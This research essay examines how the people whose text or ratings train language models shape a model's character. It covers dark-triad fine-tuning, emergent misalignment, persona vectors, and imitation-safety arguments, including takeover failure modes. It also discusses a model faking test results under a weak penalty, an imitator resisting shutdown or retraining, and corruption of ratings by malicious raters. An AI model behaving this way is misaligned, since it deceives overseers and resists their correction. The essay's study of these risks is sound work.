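A project that uploads people only has to choose a few of them, but a developer training a language model starts with text by a huge number of authors, most of whom don't know they are demonstrators. The developer could select demonstrators later, when picking a much smaller set of examples of how an assistant should behave. Whether selection is worth the effort at either stage depends on how much of a person's character a model picks up by imitating their words.

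### Authors nobody chose

Dearnaley estimates that narcissists and psychopaths wrote a few percent of the internet, mostly while trying to hide what they were like. Dearnaley bases this on an estimate that 2% to 4% of people have such traits and on the assumption that they write about as much as everyone else.

Nobody knows whether they do. If a share *b* of people have dark traits and each writes *k* times as much as other people, their share of the text is

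share of text = bk / (bk + 1 − b)

If 3% of people have the traits, they produce 8.5% of the text when they write three times as much as others, and 1.5% when they write half as much. Very active users produce much of what appears online, so their share of the text could be well above or below 3%.

Neither figure is the share of text that could teach a model to be callous, because most of what a psychopath posts is presumably about everyday subjects such as football. Suppose such people write 3% of the text, and 5% of their pages show any callousness. Their callous writing is then only 0.15% of the text.

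*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that an automatic safety classifier marked 5.5% of 500 billion tokens of training text as belonging to harmful documents. That is about 37 times the 0.15% estimated above. Unless the guess of one page in twenty is badly wrong, ordinary people wrote most of the harmful text. They lose their tempers, quote people they disagree with, and write crime novels. A model can learn how a murderer thinks from a gentle person's novel. Removing every author with dark traits would therefore leave most of the dark characters in the training text.

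Some writers hide their callousness, and Dearnaley worries that a sufficiently capable model will detect it better than most people can. A model predicts a swindler's letters more accurately if it detects the small signs that he is lying, so pretraining rewards it for learning how someone can sound kind without being kind. Whether the finished model ever behaves this way depends on its later training.

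### From many characters to one

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. By the end of pretraining, it can simulate a huge number of such characters, or personas. Post-training, meaning all later training, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

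On this view, every training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In terms of Bayes' theorem,

new odds of a callous character = old odds × (chance that a callous character gives this answer / chance that a decent one does)

Suppose the probability that the Assistant is callous starts at 3%, and developers train the model on an answer that a callous character is 20 times as likely to give as one who isn't callous. That answer raises the probability to 38%, and a second like it raises it to 93%.

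Good answers lower the probability of a callous character only if such a character would sometimes have answered differently. If a callous character gives the same answers as a decent one 99% of the time, a thousand good answers reduce its probability to almost nothing. If it gives the same answers 99.99% of the time, a thousand good answers still leave its probability at 2.7%. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but good demonstrations may fail to remove a well-hidden bad character for the same reason that extra questionnaires fail to screen out people who can pass any test.

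Some odd behaviour supports the idea that the Assistant is built out of human characters. When someone asked a Claude model why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On a rival view, the model has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant, so the Assistant's good character would give little reassurance about the model.

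Post-training also makes models slightly worse at simulating people in general. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models gave to what 208,021 participants in psychology experiments actually did. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than their pretrained versions by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and reasoning models by 0.14. The gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the pretrained versions kept improving.

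These effects suggest that post-training makes a model less like the people who wrote its training text. But the effects are small, and the drop was largest on language and reasoning tasks, so they don't show that post-training makes a model kinder or crueller than people.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices. So a developer who wants a model to act like one particular nurse who is kind can't just give it a description of her, and would probably need a lot of data on what she does.

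### Better examples in the training text

Developers can't choose who wrote the internet, but they can remove some of the text or add to it. For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers compared these methods by training four fairly small models from scratch. They removed most writing about AI from one model's training text. To the text for two others, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving either badly or well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

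| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has already learned to recognise it.

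This experiment changed what the models read about AI, but not which people they learned from. Other AI models wrote the added documents, so the good demonstrators were imaginary. That is encouraging for developers, since inventing a good character is much easier than finding an exceptionally good person. However, the experiment tested for good character with a two-option question, which is an easy test.

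*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a way to use harmful documents in training instead of deleting them. An AI model that follows a written constitution adds a short reflection to each harmful document and to an equal amount of harmless text. For example, it might add a comment to a racist rant explaining why the rant is wrong. The reflections average 53 tokens and make the training text about 0.5% longer.

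Examples seem to work better when they explain why a response is right than when they only show the right action, according to a finding cited in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). A good demonstrator should therefore be able to say why she handed in a lost wallet. In *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, Dearnaley wants many people to think through hard moral cases from different cultures' points of view, rather than leave a small AI model to interpret a short constitution. Developers would choose these demonstrators, whose examples could affect every later stage of training.

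### Models trained on dark answers

The most direct test of whether a model can pick up dark traits is in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The study began with 318 people, who filled in questionnaires on the dark triad and empathy. Most of them also judged moral dilemmas, played gambling and strategy games, and did a task in which they could earn more by misleading a stranger. People who scored higher on the dark triad felt less sympathy and took more pleasure in other people's pain. Those high in Machiavellianism were also more willing to approve of harming someone for a greater good.

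Lulla and colleagues then trained eight versions of each of seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Machiavellian version learned to give the most Machiavellian answer to each of 36 questionnaire items. The narcissistic version used 40 items and the psychopathic version up to 64, though OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of those for its models. A combined version used all three sets. Four "light" versions learned the opposite answers. Lulla and colleagues reworded some items to make half the answers "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model couldn't do well just by agreeing with everything.

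They tested the 56 new models on different questions. The table gives the averages for the original models and the dark versions:

| Test | Original | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved of harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| Approved of harm that a greater good didn't justify | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
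| Honest when it helped someone else, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 2.31 |

Training on a few dozen opinions was enough to change the models' answers to questions on quite different subjects, even though no training item contained an instruction to lie or to approve of harm in a dilemma. The light versions moved the other way, averaging 1.89 on a dark triad questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, compared with 2.73 for the original models.

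The models seem to have learned something like general nastiness, similar to the Dark Factor (D), rather than three separate traits. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, including the psychopathic one, which averaged 3.96 on that scale and 3.58 on psychopathy.

Lulla and colleagues say that the models' behaviour closely mirrored that of people with dark traits, but some of the comparisons are weak. They compare the narcissistic models' lying to that of narcissistic people, but their statistical model for predicting narcissism in people did slightly worse on new data than guessing the average. For psychopathy, neither lying nor approving of harm improved their predictions about people once they accounted for empathy, yet the psychopathic models lied more and approved of harm more.

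The fine-tuned models had also become less useful in general, because they had adapted too closely to the short answers in their training. All the tests asked for a number or a choice between two options. A model that picks "lie" in such a test might not be able to deceive a user over a week of work. Lulla and colleagues left out the gambling and strategy games, which need many turns with feedback, so the study doesn't show how the models would behave over time.

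The experiment's main limitation for choosing demonstrators is that the dark models learned only from the darkest possible answers. A callous person hired to write example answers would give mostly ordinary ones, and would be one of many writers. The experiment shows that dark characters are easy to bring out, but it did not measure how much harm one such writer would do.

### How bad lessons spread

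A model can pick up a bad character even from examples that have nothing to do with character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

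When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Marks and colleagues explain this by what the code implies about its author. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, but someone who writes flawed code for a lesson is just doing what the teacher asked.

If this is right, a demonstrator's real character matters less than the character their work suggests. A callous programmer who writes excellent code may do no harm, while a kind but sloppy one could make the model worse. Developers should therefore check demonstrators' skill as carefully as their morals.

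They can also check the effect on the model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains a method from 2025 called persona vectors. Researchers describe a trait in words, have the model produce answers with and without it, and record the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

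Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait, without retraining. Researchers can also use *v* to monitor how strong the trait is. Researchers later built ten vectors, one for each end of each of the five traits in the standard model of personality, and combined them to control several traits at once. A developer could use a vector for callousness to test whether a new batch of demonstrations had made a model more callous. Demonstrators would find this test much harder to fake than a questionnaire.

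Nadaf used a related method to find out where the bad character comes from. An ordinary model read the same answers twice, once after an introduction that called the speaker reckless and once after one that called the speaker careful. Since only the introduction changed, the difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. The pattern of differences was similar across four unrelated subjects.

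Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf blocked the pattern throughout fine-tuning, none were, and blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad advice made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that fine-tuning brought out a character the model could already play.

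The evidence comes from a single model of moderate size, though, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the task it was being fine-tuned on. Contrary to the original finding, flawed code produced no more misaligned answers in this model than the same code presented as teaching material. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support of a different kind, reporting that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned its answers will be afterwards.

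Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data caused worse misalignment when it was spread over four subjects. A bad demonstrator who writes about many subjects may therefore do more harm than one who writes the same amount about a single subject.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the examples. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues accounted for the length of the answers.

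It is also unclear how much emergent misalignment has to do with psychopathy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of bad behaviour and notes that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. For example, of two models with a rate of 20%, one might sound cruel and the other might give reckless advice.

### Copying one careful person

Some proposals would rely on very few demonstrators, perhaps only one. The best known is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. Suppose the demonstrator is a careful doctor, and her first AI assistants are copies of a model trained to imitate her. If someone asks her whether a city should close a hospital, she gives the assistants smaller questions about costs, travel times and patients, and combines their answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answers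 directly, and copies of it replace the assistants in the next round.

If she always splits a question into five smaller questions, her answer in the first round uses her judgement six times, once for herself and once for each assistant. In the second round each assistant's answer uses six judgements, so the total is 31, and by the fourth round it is 781. The hope is that the system will become far more capable than she is while every step remains something she would have done.

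But her blind spots affect all 781 judgements, and a cruel streak would too. Copying errors could also build up. If each round preserved 99% of her carefulness, only 82% would remain after twenty rounds.

Using ten people would spread the risk, as it would with uploads. Who does which job would also matter, because a dangerous person who combines the final answers can overrule everyone else, while one who estimates travel times can only enter a false number that somebody might check. Developers could rotate the jobs and have a second person review every final answer.

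Simple imitation, without these repeated rounds, may not produce a system better than its demonstrators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect it to, and proposes asking a model to predict the work of people who don't exist yet, such as a brilliant and honest scientist thirty years from now. Developers would be describing a demonstrator instead of choosing one, and the model would fill in the rest of the scientist's character, perhaps wrongly.

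Another design has the AI ask a chosen human mentor for help. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that assumes the worst about options it doesn't understand and leaves those decisions to the mentor. They show that the agent can come to perform at least about as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. They also argue, more informally, that it would do much better than some mentors. But the agent relies on the mentor to act safely whenever it asks for help, so a reckless mentor would undermine its safety.

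### Whether imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, which training pushes against.

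They reply to six arguments that something inside the imitator could go wrong anyway:

| Possible failure | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| The part that decides what to think about seeks power in order to predict better | It has only ever affected its own calculation, so it has no reason to believe it can affect the outside world |
| The imitator suspects that distant intelligent beings are producing its data, and copies "mistakes" they have planted | A theory that leaves out these beings explains the data just as well and is simpler |
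| It learns to reach people's goals in the best possible way, because that is simpler than reaching them as a human would | Its data is full of people who don't take over the world to get things done |
| It continues a story in which a superintelligent AI takes over | Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the story won't contain a plan that works |
| It needs a planner inside it to imitate human planning, and the planner takes over | Working out a plan is different from carrying it out |
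| A part with its own goals imitates well during training and rebels later | Training wears away any part that doesn't improve the imitation |

The third argument comes from David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Krueger expects a good imitator of human decisions to end up with something like a human planning process. That seems likely, but a process that plans as people do would also stop where people stop. Cohen and Hutter are less sure of their last reply because it depends on how future AI systems are built.

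Even without hidden planners, the main argument for the safety of imitators has a weakness. It relies on the fact that no human has ever controlled all of humanity, but no human has ever had the chance. Some conquerors took as much as they could, and a faithful imitation of one might take everything if it could. Imitators may be safe mostly because they would have only human abilities, but they would exceed those abilities if developers ran them very fast or in huge numbers.

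The claim about extinction is more convincing, since even most tyrants want people to rule. But an AI system could enslave people or torture its enemies without killing everyone. The wish to hurt particular people is fairly common, so an AI that imitates people might learn it. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think that imitating almost anyone would avoid extinction, but the choice of whom to imitate still matters for every lesser harm.

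### Whether kindness survives further training

Cohen and Hutter's reassurance applies only to imitation. They think systems trained by reinforcement learning to reach long-term goals as competently as possible are much more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Modern language models go through both kinds of training.

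The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that the friendliness of today's models comes from imitation and will not last. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. Byrnes sees only two ways in which an AI system could do something impressive:

1. It can imitate people who know how to do it. Most people aren't ruthless, so the imitation isn't either.
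2. It can search for whatever actions lead to the result it wants. Nothing in such a search favours kindness, so the system will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it.

Byrnes thinks that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, but that superintelligence will need the second method. Humans invented writing, science and industry without anyone to copy. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make similar progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they could do this only by testing what works, and that over the centuries this testing would dilute what they had learned from people, so a rule against lying might become a rule against getting caught lying.

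Humans pursue goals but mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes credits this to social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to build into an AI system. One reader replied that a model might pick up something like those instincts by imitation and use them to guide its search for new ideas. Byrnes answers that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate learning in a way that carries over to a new subject.

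That answer depends on the limits of language models in early 2026, and developers have been using more and more reinforcement learning. If models can learn to make discoveries and stay friendly, Byrnes is wrong about what is possible, but the warning about what happens by default could still be right. Another reader discussing *The persona selection model* raises the milder possibility that a lot of reinforcement learning would gradually distort the Assistant's character rather than replace it.

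Developers already try to keep reinforcement learning from straying too far from imitation. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the model does things that the imitator would rarely do. For an action that the new model always takes, this comes to

score = reward − β × ln(1 / p)

Here *p* is the probability that the imitator would take the action, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose β is 1 and faking a test result earns 5 points more than reporting it honestly. If the imitator would fake the result one time in 1,000, the penalty is 6.9 points, which is more than faking gains.

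*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail. In a strange situation, where it is hard to predict what people would do, a careful predictor assigns a fair probability to many odd actions. If it assigns a one in 20 chance to a person faking the result, the penalty falls to 3.0, which is less than the model gains by faking. The model can even gain by steering towards strange situations. A post about the paper describes the proposed remedy, an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The person who answers then becomes an important demonstrator, because the questions will be about cases nobody foresaw.

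### Whether the motives need to be human

So far the goal has been a model with the motives of a decent person. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a safe AI needs such motives. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI systems will develop a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would create a world worthless to humans.

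Carlsmith accepts that a system with even slightly wrong long-term goals could be disastrous if it pursued them with enough power. But he thinks developers should avoid building such systems. He wants AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses to deceive people or seize power, whatever its other motives. He compares this AI to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

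Copying human motives too faithfully could be a problem. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI that perfectly imitated a kind nurse might resist being switched off or retrained. Developers need to be able to do both if they find a mistake.

On Carlsmith's view, developers could choose demonstrators for a narrower set of habits. A rather cold air traffic controller who always follows the rules, admits errors and hands over at the end of her shift might be a better example than a warm-hearted rebel. These habits would also be easier to check for than love of humanity.

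Giving up on human motives has a drawback. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AI systems smarter than people. Human-like motives are at least familiar, so demonstrators with good character are still useful as a backup when the rules don't cover something.

### What selection can achieve

Screening the people who wrote the pretraining text isn't worth attempting. It would mean testing millions of strangers, and the text would still contain villains invented by decent people. Adding good examples takes much less effort and, in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, worked better than removing text.

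Choosing the people who write examples for fine-tuning is far more worthwhile, because there are fewer of them and each has more influence. They are also safer than uploads, since developers can read everything they contribute. A manipulator who wants to keep the job has to write kind and honest answers, and the model learns from those answers. The main danger is work that looks fine but isn't, such as code with a hidden flaw, so an expert should check it regardless of how the writer scores on personality tests.

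How much screening helps after reinforcement learning depends on how much extra reward the bad behavior earns. Suppose 3% of demonstrators would do some cruel thing and the rest never would, so that a perfect imitator does it 3% of the time. With β at 1, the penalty for always doing it is 3.5 points. If screening removes nine-tenths of the cruel demonstrators, the penalty rises to 5.8, which outweighs an extra reward of 5 points but not one of 10. Even perfect screening would leave the penalty finite, because a model that has read about enough villains always assigns cruelty some probability. To prevent cruelty that earns 10 points, developers would have to stop rewarding it.

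## Choosing raters

A rater only chooses between answers that an AI system has already written, so a callous rater can pass on much less of their character than a callous demonstrator can. Raters can still do harm by choosing badly, and those who do may be tired or dishonest rather than callous.

### From a comparison to behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks the model to help her reply to a sister who forgot her birthday. The model writes four to nine responses, and one rater ranks them. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

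The reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, gives each reply a score. Let *P* be the chance it gave to the reply that the rater went on to choose. Training then shifts the two scores in favour of that reply, by an amount proportional to

1 − P

A choice therefore changes the scores more when the reward model gave it a lower probability. If raters choose a gentle reply over a sarcastic one 90% of the time, the scores settle where the reward model predicts 90%, with the gentle reply 2.2 points ahead. At that point, nine small increases in its lead offset one large decrease.

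The language model then practises on about 31,000 prompts, and training shifts it towards replies that score well.

A choice between two replies reveals very little about a rater's character. It contains at most one bit of information, most of it about the replies. A ranking of nine replies contains at most 18.5 bits. OpenAI's raters ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 830 each if they shared the work equally. Even if every ranking had nine replies, each rater contributed no more information than a page of typing.

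Together, the raters had a large effect. They preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Part of this improvement came from example answers the raters also wrote.

### How laboratories recruit raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Candidates had to agree with OpenAI's researchers at least roughly 75% of the time about which texts were sensitive, and equally often about which answers were better. They also wrote answers to delicate questions, and these answers had to score about 6 out of 7 on average. Finally, they said which groups they could recognise offensive speech about. A manipulator who guessed what OpenAI wanted could have met all these requirements.

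The tests may not have made much difference. Ouyang and colleagues also hired people from the same suppliers without testing them. The untested raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the tested raters, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. These results are reassuring about ordinary freelancers, but one callous person in forty would hardly change the averages.

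*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) looked for similar details in the public documents of six families of AI models. For an early version of its method, Anthropic mostly hired American crowd workers who had already done a lot of work on the platform. It didn't filter them by the quality of their ratings, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Meta tested candidates' grammar, reading, writing and handling of sensitive topics, though it may have tested only the people who wrote example answers. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen don't explain how the companies chose raters.

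Chalkidis found that newer documents generally contain less about raters than early ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions that the platforms supplying its workers must offer fair pay and safe conditions, but gives no criteria for choosing them. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI companies on openness, gave Anthropic no points for disclosing where its human data comes from or what instructions it gives. Anthropic had replied that further details of its sources were proprietary.

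No laboratory is publicly known to screen raters for dark traits, but laboratories disclose so little that one could be doing so privately. Suppliers already offer something similar. In *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, Asplund interviews White, whose company supplies raters to leading laboratories. White says that clients can choose among about 200,000 people by thousands of attributes, including a growing number of personality traits, such as resilience, perceptiveness, reasonableness and calmness under pressure. Prolific has an interest in selling such profiles, and selecting for calmness and perceptiveness could still admit psychopaths.

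### Whether raters' traits change their ratings

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether raters with dark traits choose different answers than other raters do. Lulla and colleagues did make models nastier, but they trained them directly on dark answers rather than on anyone's choices between two answers.

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in AI, includes a small pilot on raters' traits. Three raters made predictions about the people in seven conversations, and they didn't reliably do better with people who resembled them in personality, education or gender. With only two raters, sharing a person's gender had seemed to matter a great deal, with a correlation of 0.78, but the effect collapsed when a third rater was added. A pilot this small could easily miss a real effect. It also tested raters' similarity to the people they judged, not their kindness.

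*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares experts, other people and AI raters by the traits they encourage in a model. All three groups encouraged similar traits, experts least strongly and AI raters most strongly. In data from general chats, raters favoured long, well-formatted, confident and factually correct answers, which selfish and generous people might both want.

Many ratings may not reflect a firm preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people recruited through Prolific to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. One time in five, the explanation page showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

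Wu's participants may have chosen for a good reason and then read the second page carelessly, so the result doesn't show that 91% of ratings are worthless. But they also agreed with the existing ratings of the same answers only 56% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. With this much disagreement among ordinary people, a developer would struggle to identify a callous rater from a few dozen ratings.

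### Callous, careless and malicious raters

A callous rater with no motive to mislead may rate answers honestly. Only 6.9% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved sensitive content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. If 4.5% of raters are callous and choose differently only on sensitive prompts, they affect at most 0.3% of ratings. The danger is greatest when someone other than the user would suffer. If a man wants help humiliating his former wife, for example, a sadist might sincerely think the cruellest answer is the most helpful.

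A careless rater clicks quickly to get paid. Simple check questions catch many such people, whatever their character, but a sadist who answers carefully would pass. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a survey in which researchers gave online workers 15 writing tasks and three check questions, one of which was how many Rs there are in "strawberry".

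A malicious rater deliberately chooses worse answers to change the system. He may have no dark traits. He could be an activist who thinks he is saving the country, or someone who took a bribe to pay for his daughter's operation. He will answer the check questions correctly, and he may also pass a personality test.

The table uses the earlier example of the gentle and sarcastic replies. Ordinary raters choose the gentle reply 90% of the time, and it scores 2.2 points higher. The figures in the second column are assumptions.

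| Type of rater | Chooses the gentle reply | Score gap if 4.5% of raters are like this | Share of such raters that would halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callous, no motive to mislead | 70% | 2.10 | 75% |
| Careless | 50% | 2.01 | 37.5% |
| Malicious | 0% | 1.81 | 16.7% |

Even when 4.5% of the raters are of one of these types, the gentle reply scores higher, so the model still learns to be gentle. The smaller gap matters when a sarcastic reply has some other advantage. If being much funnier were worth 1.9 points, the sarcastic reply would score higher with 4.5% malicious raters, but not with 4.5% careless ones.

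Wu measured something similar by swapping randomly chosen ratings in a public dataset and training reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the ratings were wrong in a small model's training data, and about 33% in a larger model's. Someone who picks at random is wrong half the time, so about a third of raters would have to pick at random to do this much damage to the small model, and about two-thirds to the larger one.

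The usual quality check, the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices, would probably miss the problem until it was serious. With 10% of ratings swapped, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Swapping the 30% of ratings where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% where they were furthest apart left it largely intact. Tired raters are therefore a concern, since they presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls.

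If someone chooses which ratings to corrupt, a much smaller share can matter. *SAFER* (2025) tested shares between 0.5% and 5% and found that the larger shares could noticeably damage a reward model's judgement. One rater in a team of 40 provides 2.5% of the ratings, so even one malicious rater is a concern. Developers can limit the damage by assigning comparisons at random, so that no rater can pick the ones that matter most.

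### Forty raters and panels of five

The table shows the chance that a team of 40 raters includes at least one person with a dangerous disposition, and the chance that such people form a majority on a panel of five. The first is calculated with the formula used earlier for ten uploads, assuming raters are independent. The base rates are the PCL-R figure, the pooled rate for all adults and the uncertain figure for workers in organisations.

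| Base rate | At least one among 40 | At least three on a panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 38% | 0.002% |
| 4.5% | 84% | 0.09% |
| 12.9% | 99.6% | 1.8% |

A large team will probably include someone dangerous, but that person usually makes only a small share of the decisions. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, for cost reasons. If 4.5% of raters are dangerous, they would decide 4.5% of these comparisons. If panels of five decided by majority vote, dangerous raters would hold a majority in about one comparison in 1,200.

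Panels therefore work much better than the fairly good personality test in the earlier examples, which lowered the rate from 4.5% to 1.04%. A panel of five needs five times as many ratings, but it also corrects honest mistakes. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made independent errors, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's raters would mean each was wrong about 16% of the time, while a majority of five would be wrong about 3% of the time.

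Real raters aren't fully independent. A dangerous rater might recommend the job to like-minded friends, or open several accounts and vote five times. Suppose nine panels in ten come from a supplier where 2% of raters are dangerous, and the tenth comes from one where 27% are. The average is still 4.5%, but dangerous people now form a majority on about 1.3% of panels, roughly 15 times as many as if raters were independent. A developer can reduce this risk by checking identities and drawing each panel from several suppliers.

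Decent raters can also all make the same mistake, for instance because they follow the same bad instruction, and adding more raters like them won't correct it. OpenAI's raters shared a chat room where researchers answered their questions. While producing training data, the raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, though OpenAI reversed this order for its final tests.

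### Averages and medians

Some systems ask raters how much they like an answer, so a rater can exaggerate. Suppose five raters score a reply from 0 to 10, and their honest scores are 3, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 6.2 and the median, or middle score, is 7. If the first rater gives 0 instead of 3, the average falls to 5.6 but the median is still 7. No score he could give would change the median, because the middle two of the other four scores are both 7.

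Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what raters can gain by lying. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The existing methods they examined aren't strategyproof. They prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of one of these methods almost as bad as possible. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about.

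With *k* raters, a completely strategyproof method may give them only 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best possible system would. The proof relies on a theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can ignore what nearly everyone wants. The 1/*k* figure is a worst case, and typical results could be much better.

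Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, such as politeness or detail, and then takes the median weight for each feature. Where the estimates are uncertain, the method uses the least favorable plausible values. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the possible gain.

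These guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold for language models. The method needs a list of the relevant features in advance, and the system must be able to adjust each one separately, which is hard when features conflict, as brevity and detail do. Each rater must also make enough comparisons for the method to estimate their weights. Even so, the basic idea seems useful for any developer who doesn't fully trust every rater.

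### Decent minorities

Majority voting overrides a decent minority as effectively as a cruel one. Suppose 4.5% of raters use wheelchairs and can tell that an answer about travel would leave a disabled user stranded. They would form a majority on only 0.09% of panels, the same share as dangerous raters would if they were equally common.

Medians also don't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose four raters find a joke mildly funny and score it +1, while a fifth belongs to the group it mocks and scores it −10. A model trained on the median score, +1, learns to tell the joke, while one trained on the average, −1.2, learns to avoid it. Using the average would protect the fifth rater, but it would also let a malicious rater block any answer by pretending to be deeply hurt.

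Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group on texts that particularly affect that group. This would help, but the developer would have to decide which groups to include and who belongs to them. OpenAI said it couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates what kinds of offensive speech they could recognise. Chalkidis warns of a wider "flattening effect", in which training many models towards the same few goals leaves less room for cultural differences.

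A developer could also ask dissenting raters for their reasons and have someone with relevant experience read them. The developer couldn't do this for every split vote, because if each rater disagrees with the right answer 16% of the time, about 58% of panels of five will be split. It might be practical for the roughly 7% of prompts that involve sensitive content, which is also where a callous majority would do the most damage.

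### Written constitutions and their authors

Many developers now let an AI model do some of the rating. The model compares two answers against a written principle, such as a rule to prefer the more honest answer, and picks the one that fits it better. The reward model learns from these choices as it would from a person's. At Anthropic, the principles come from Claude's constitution.

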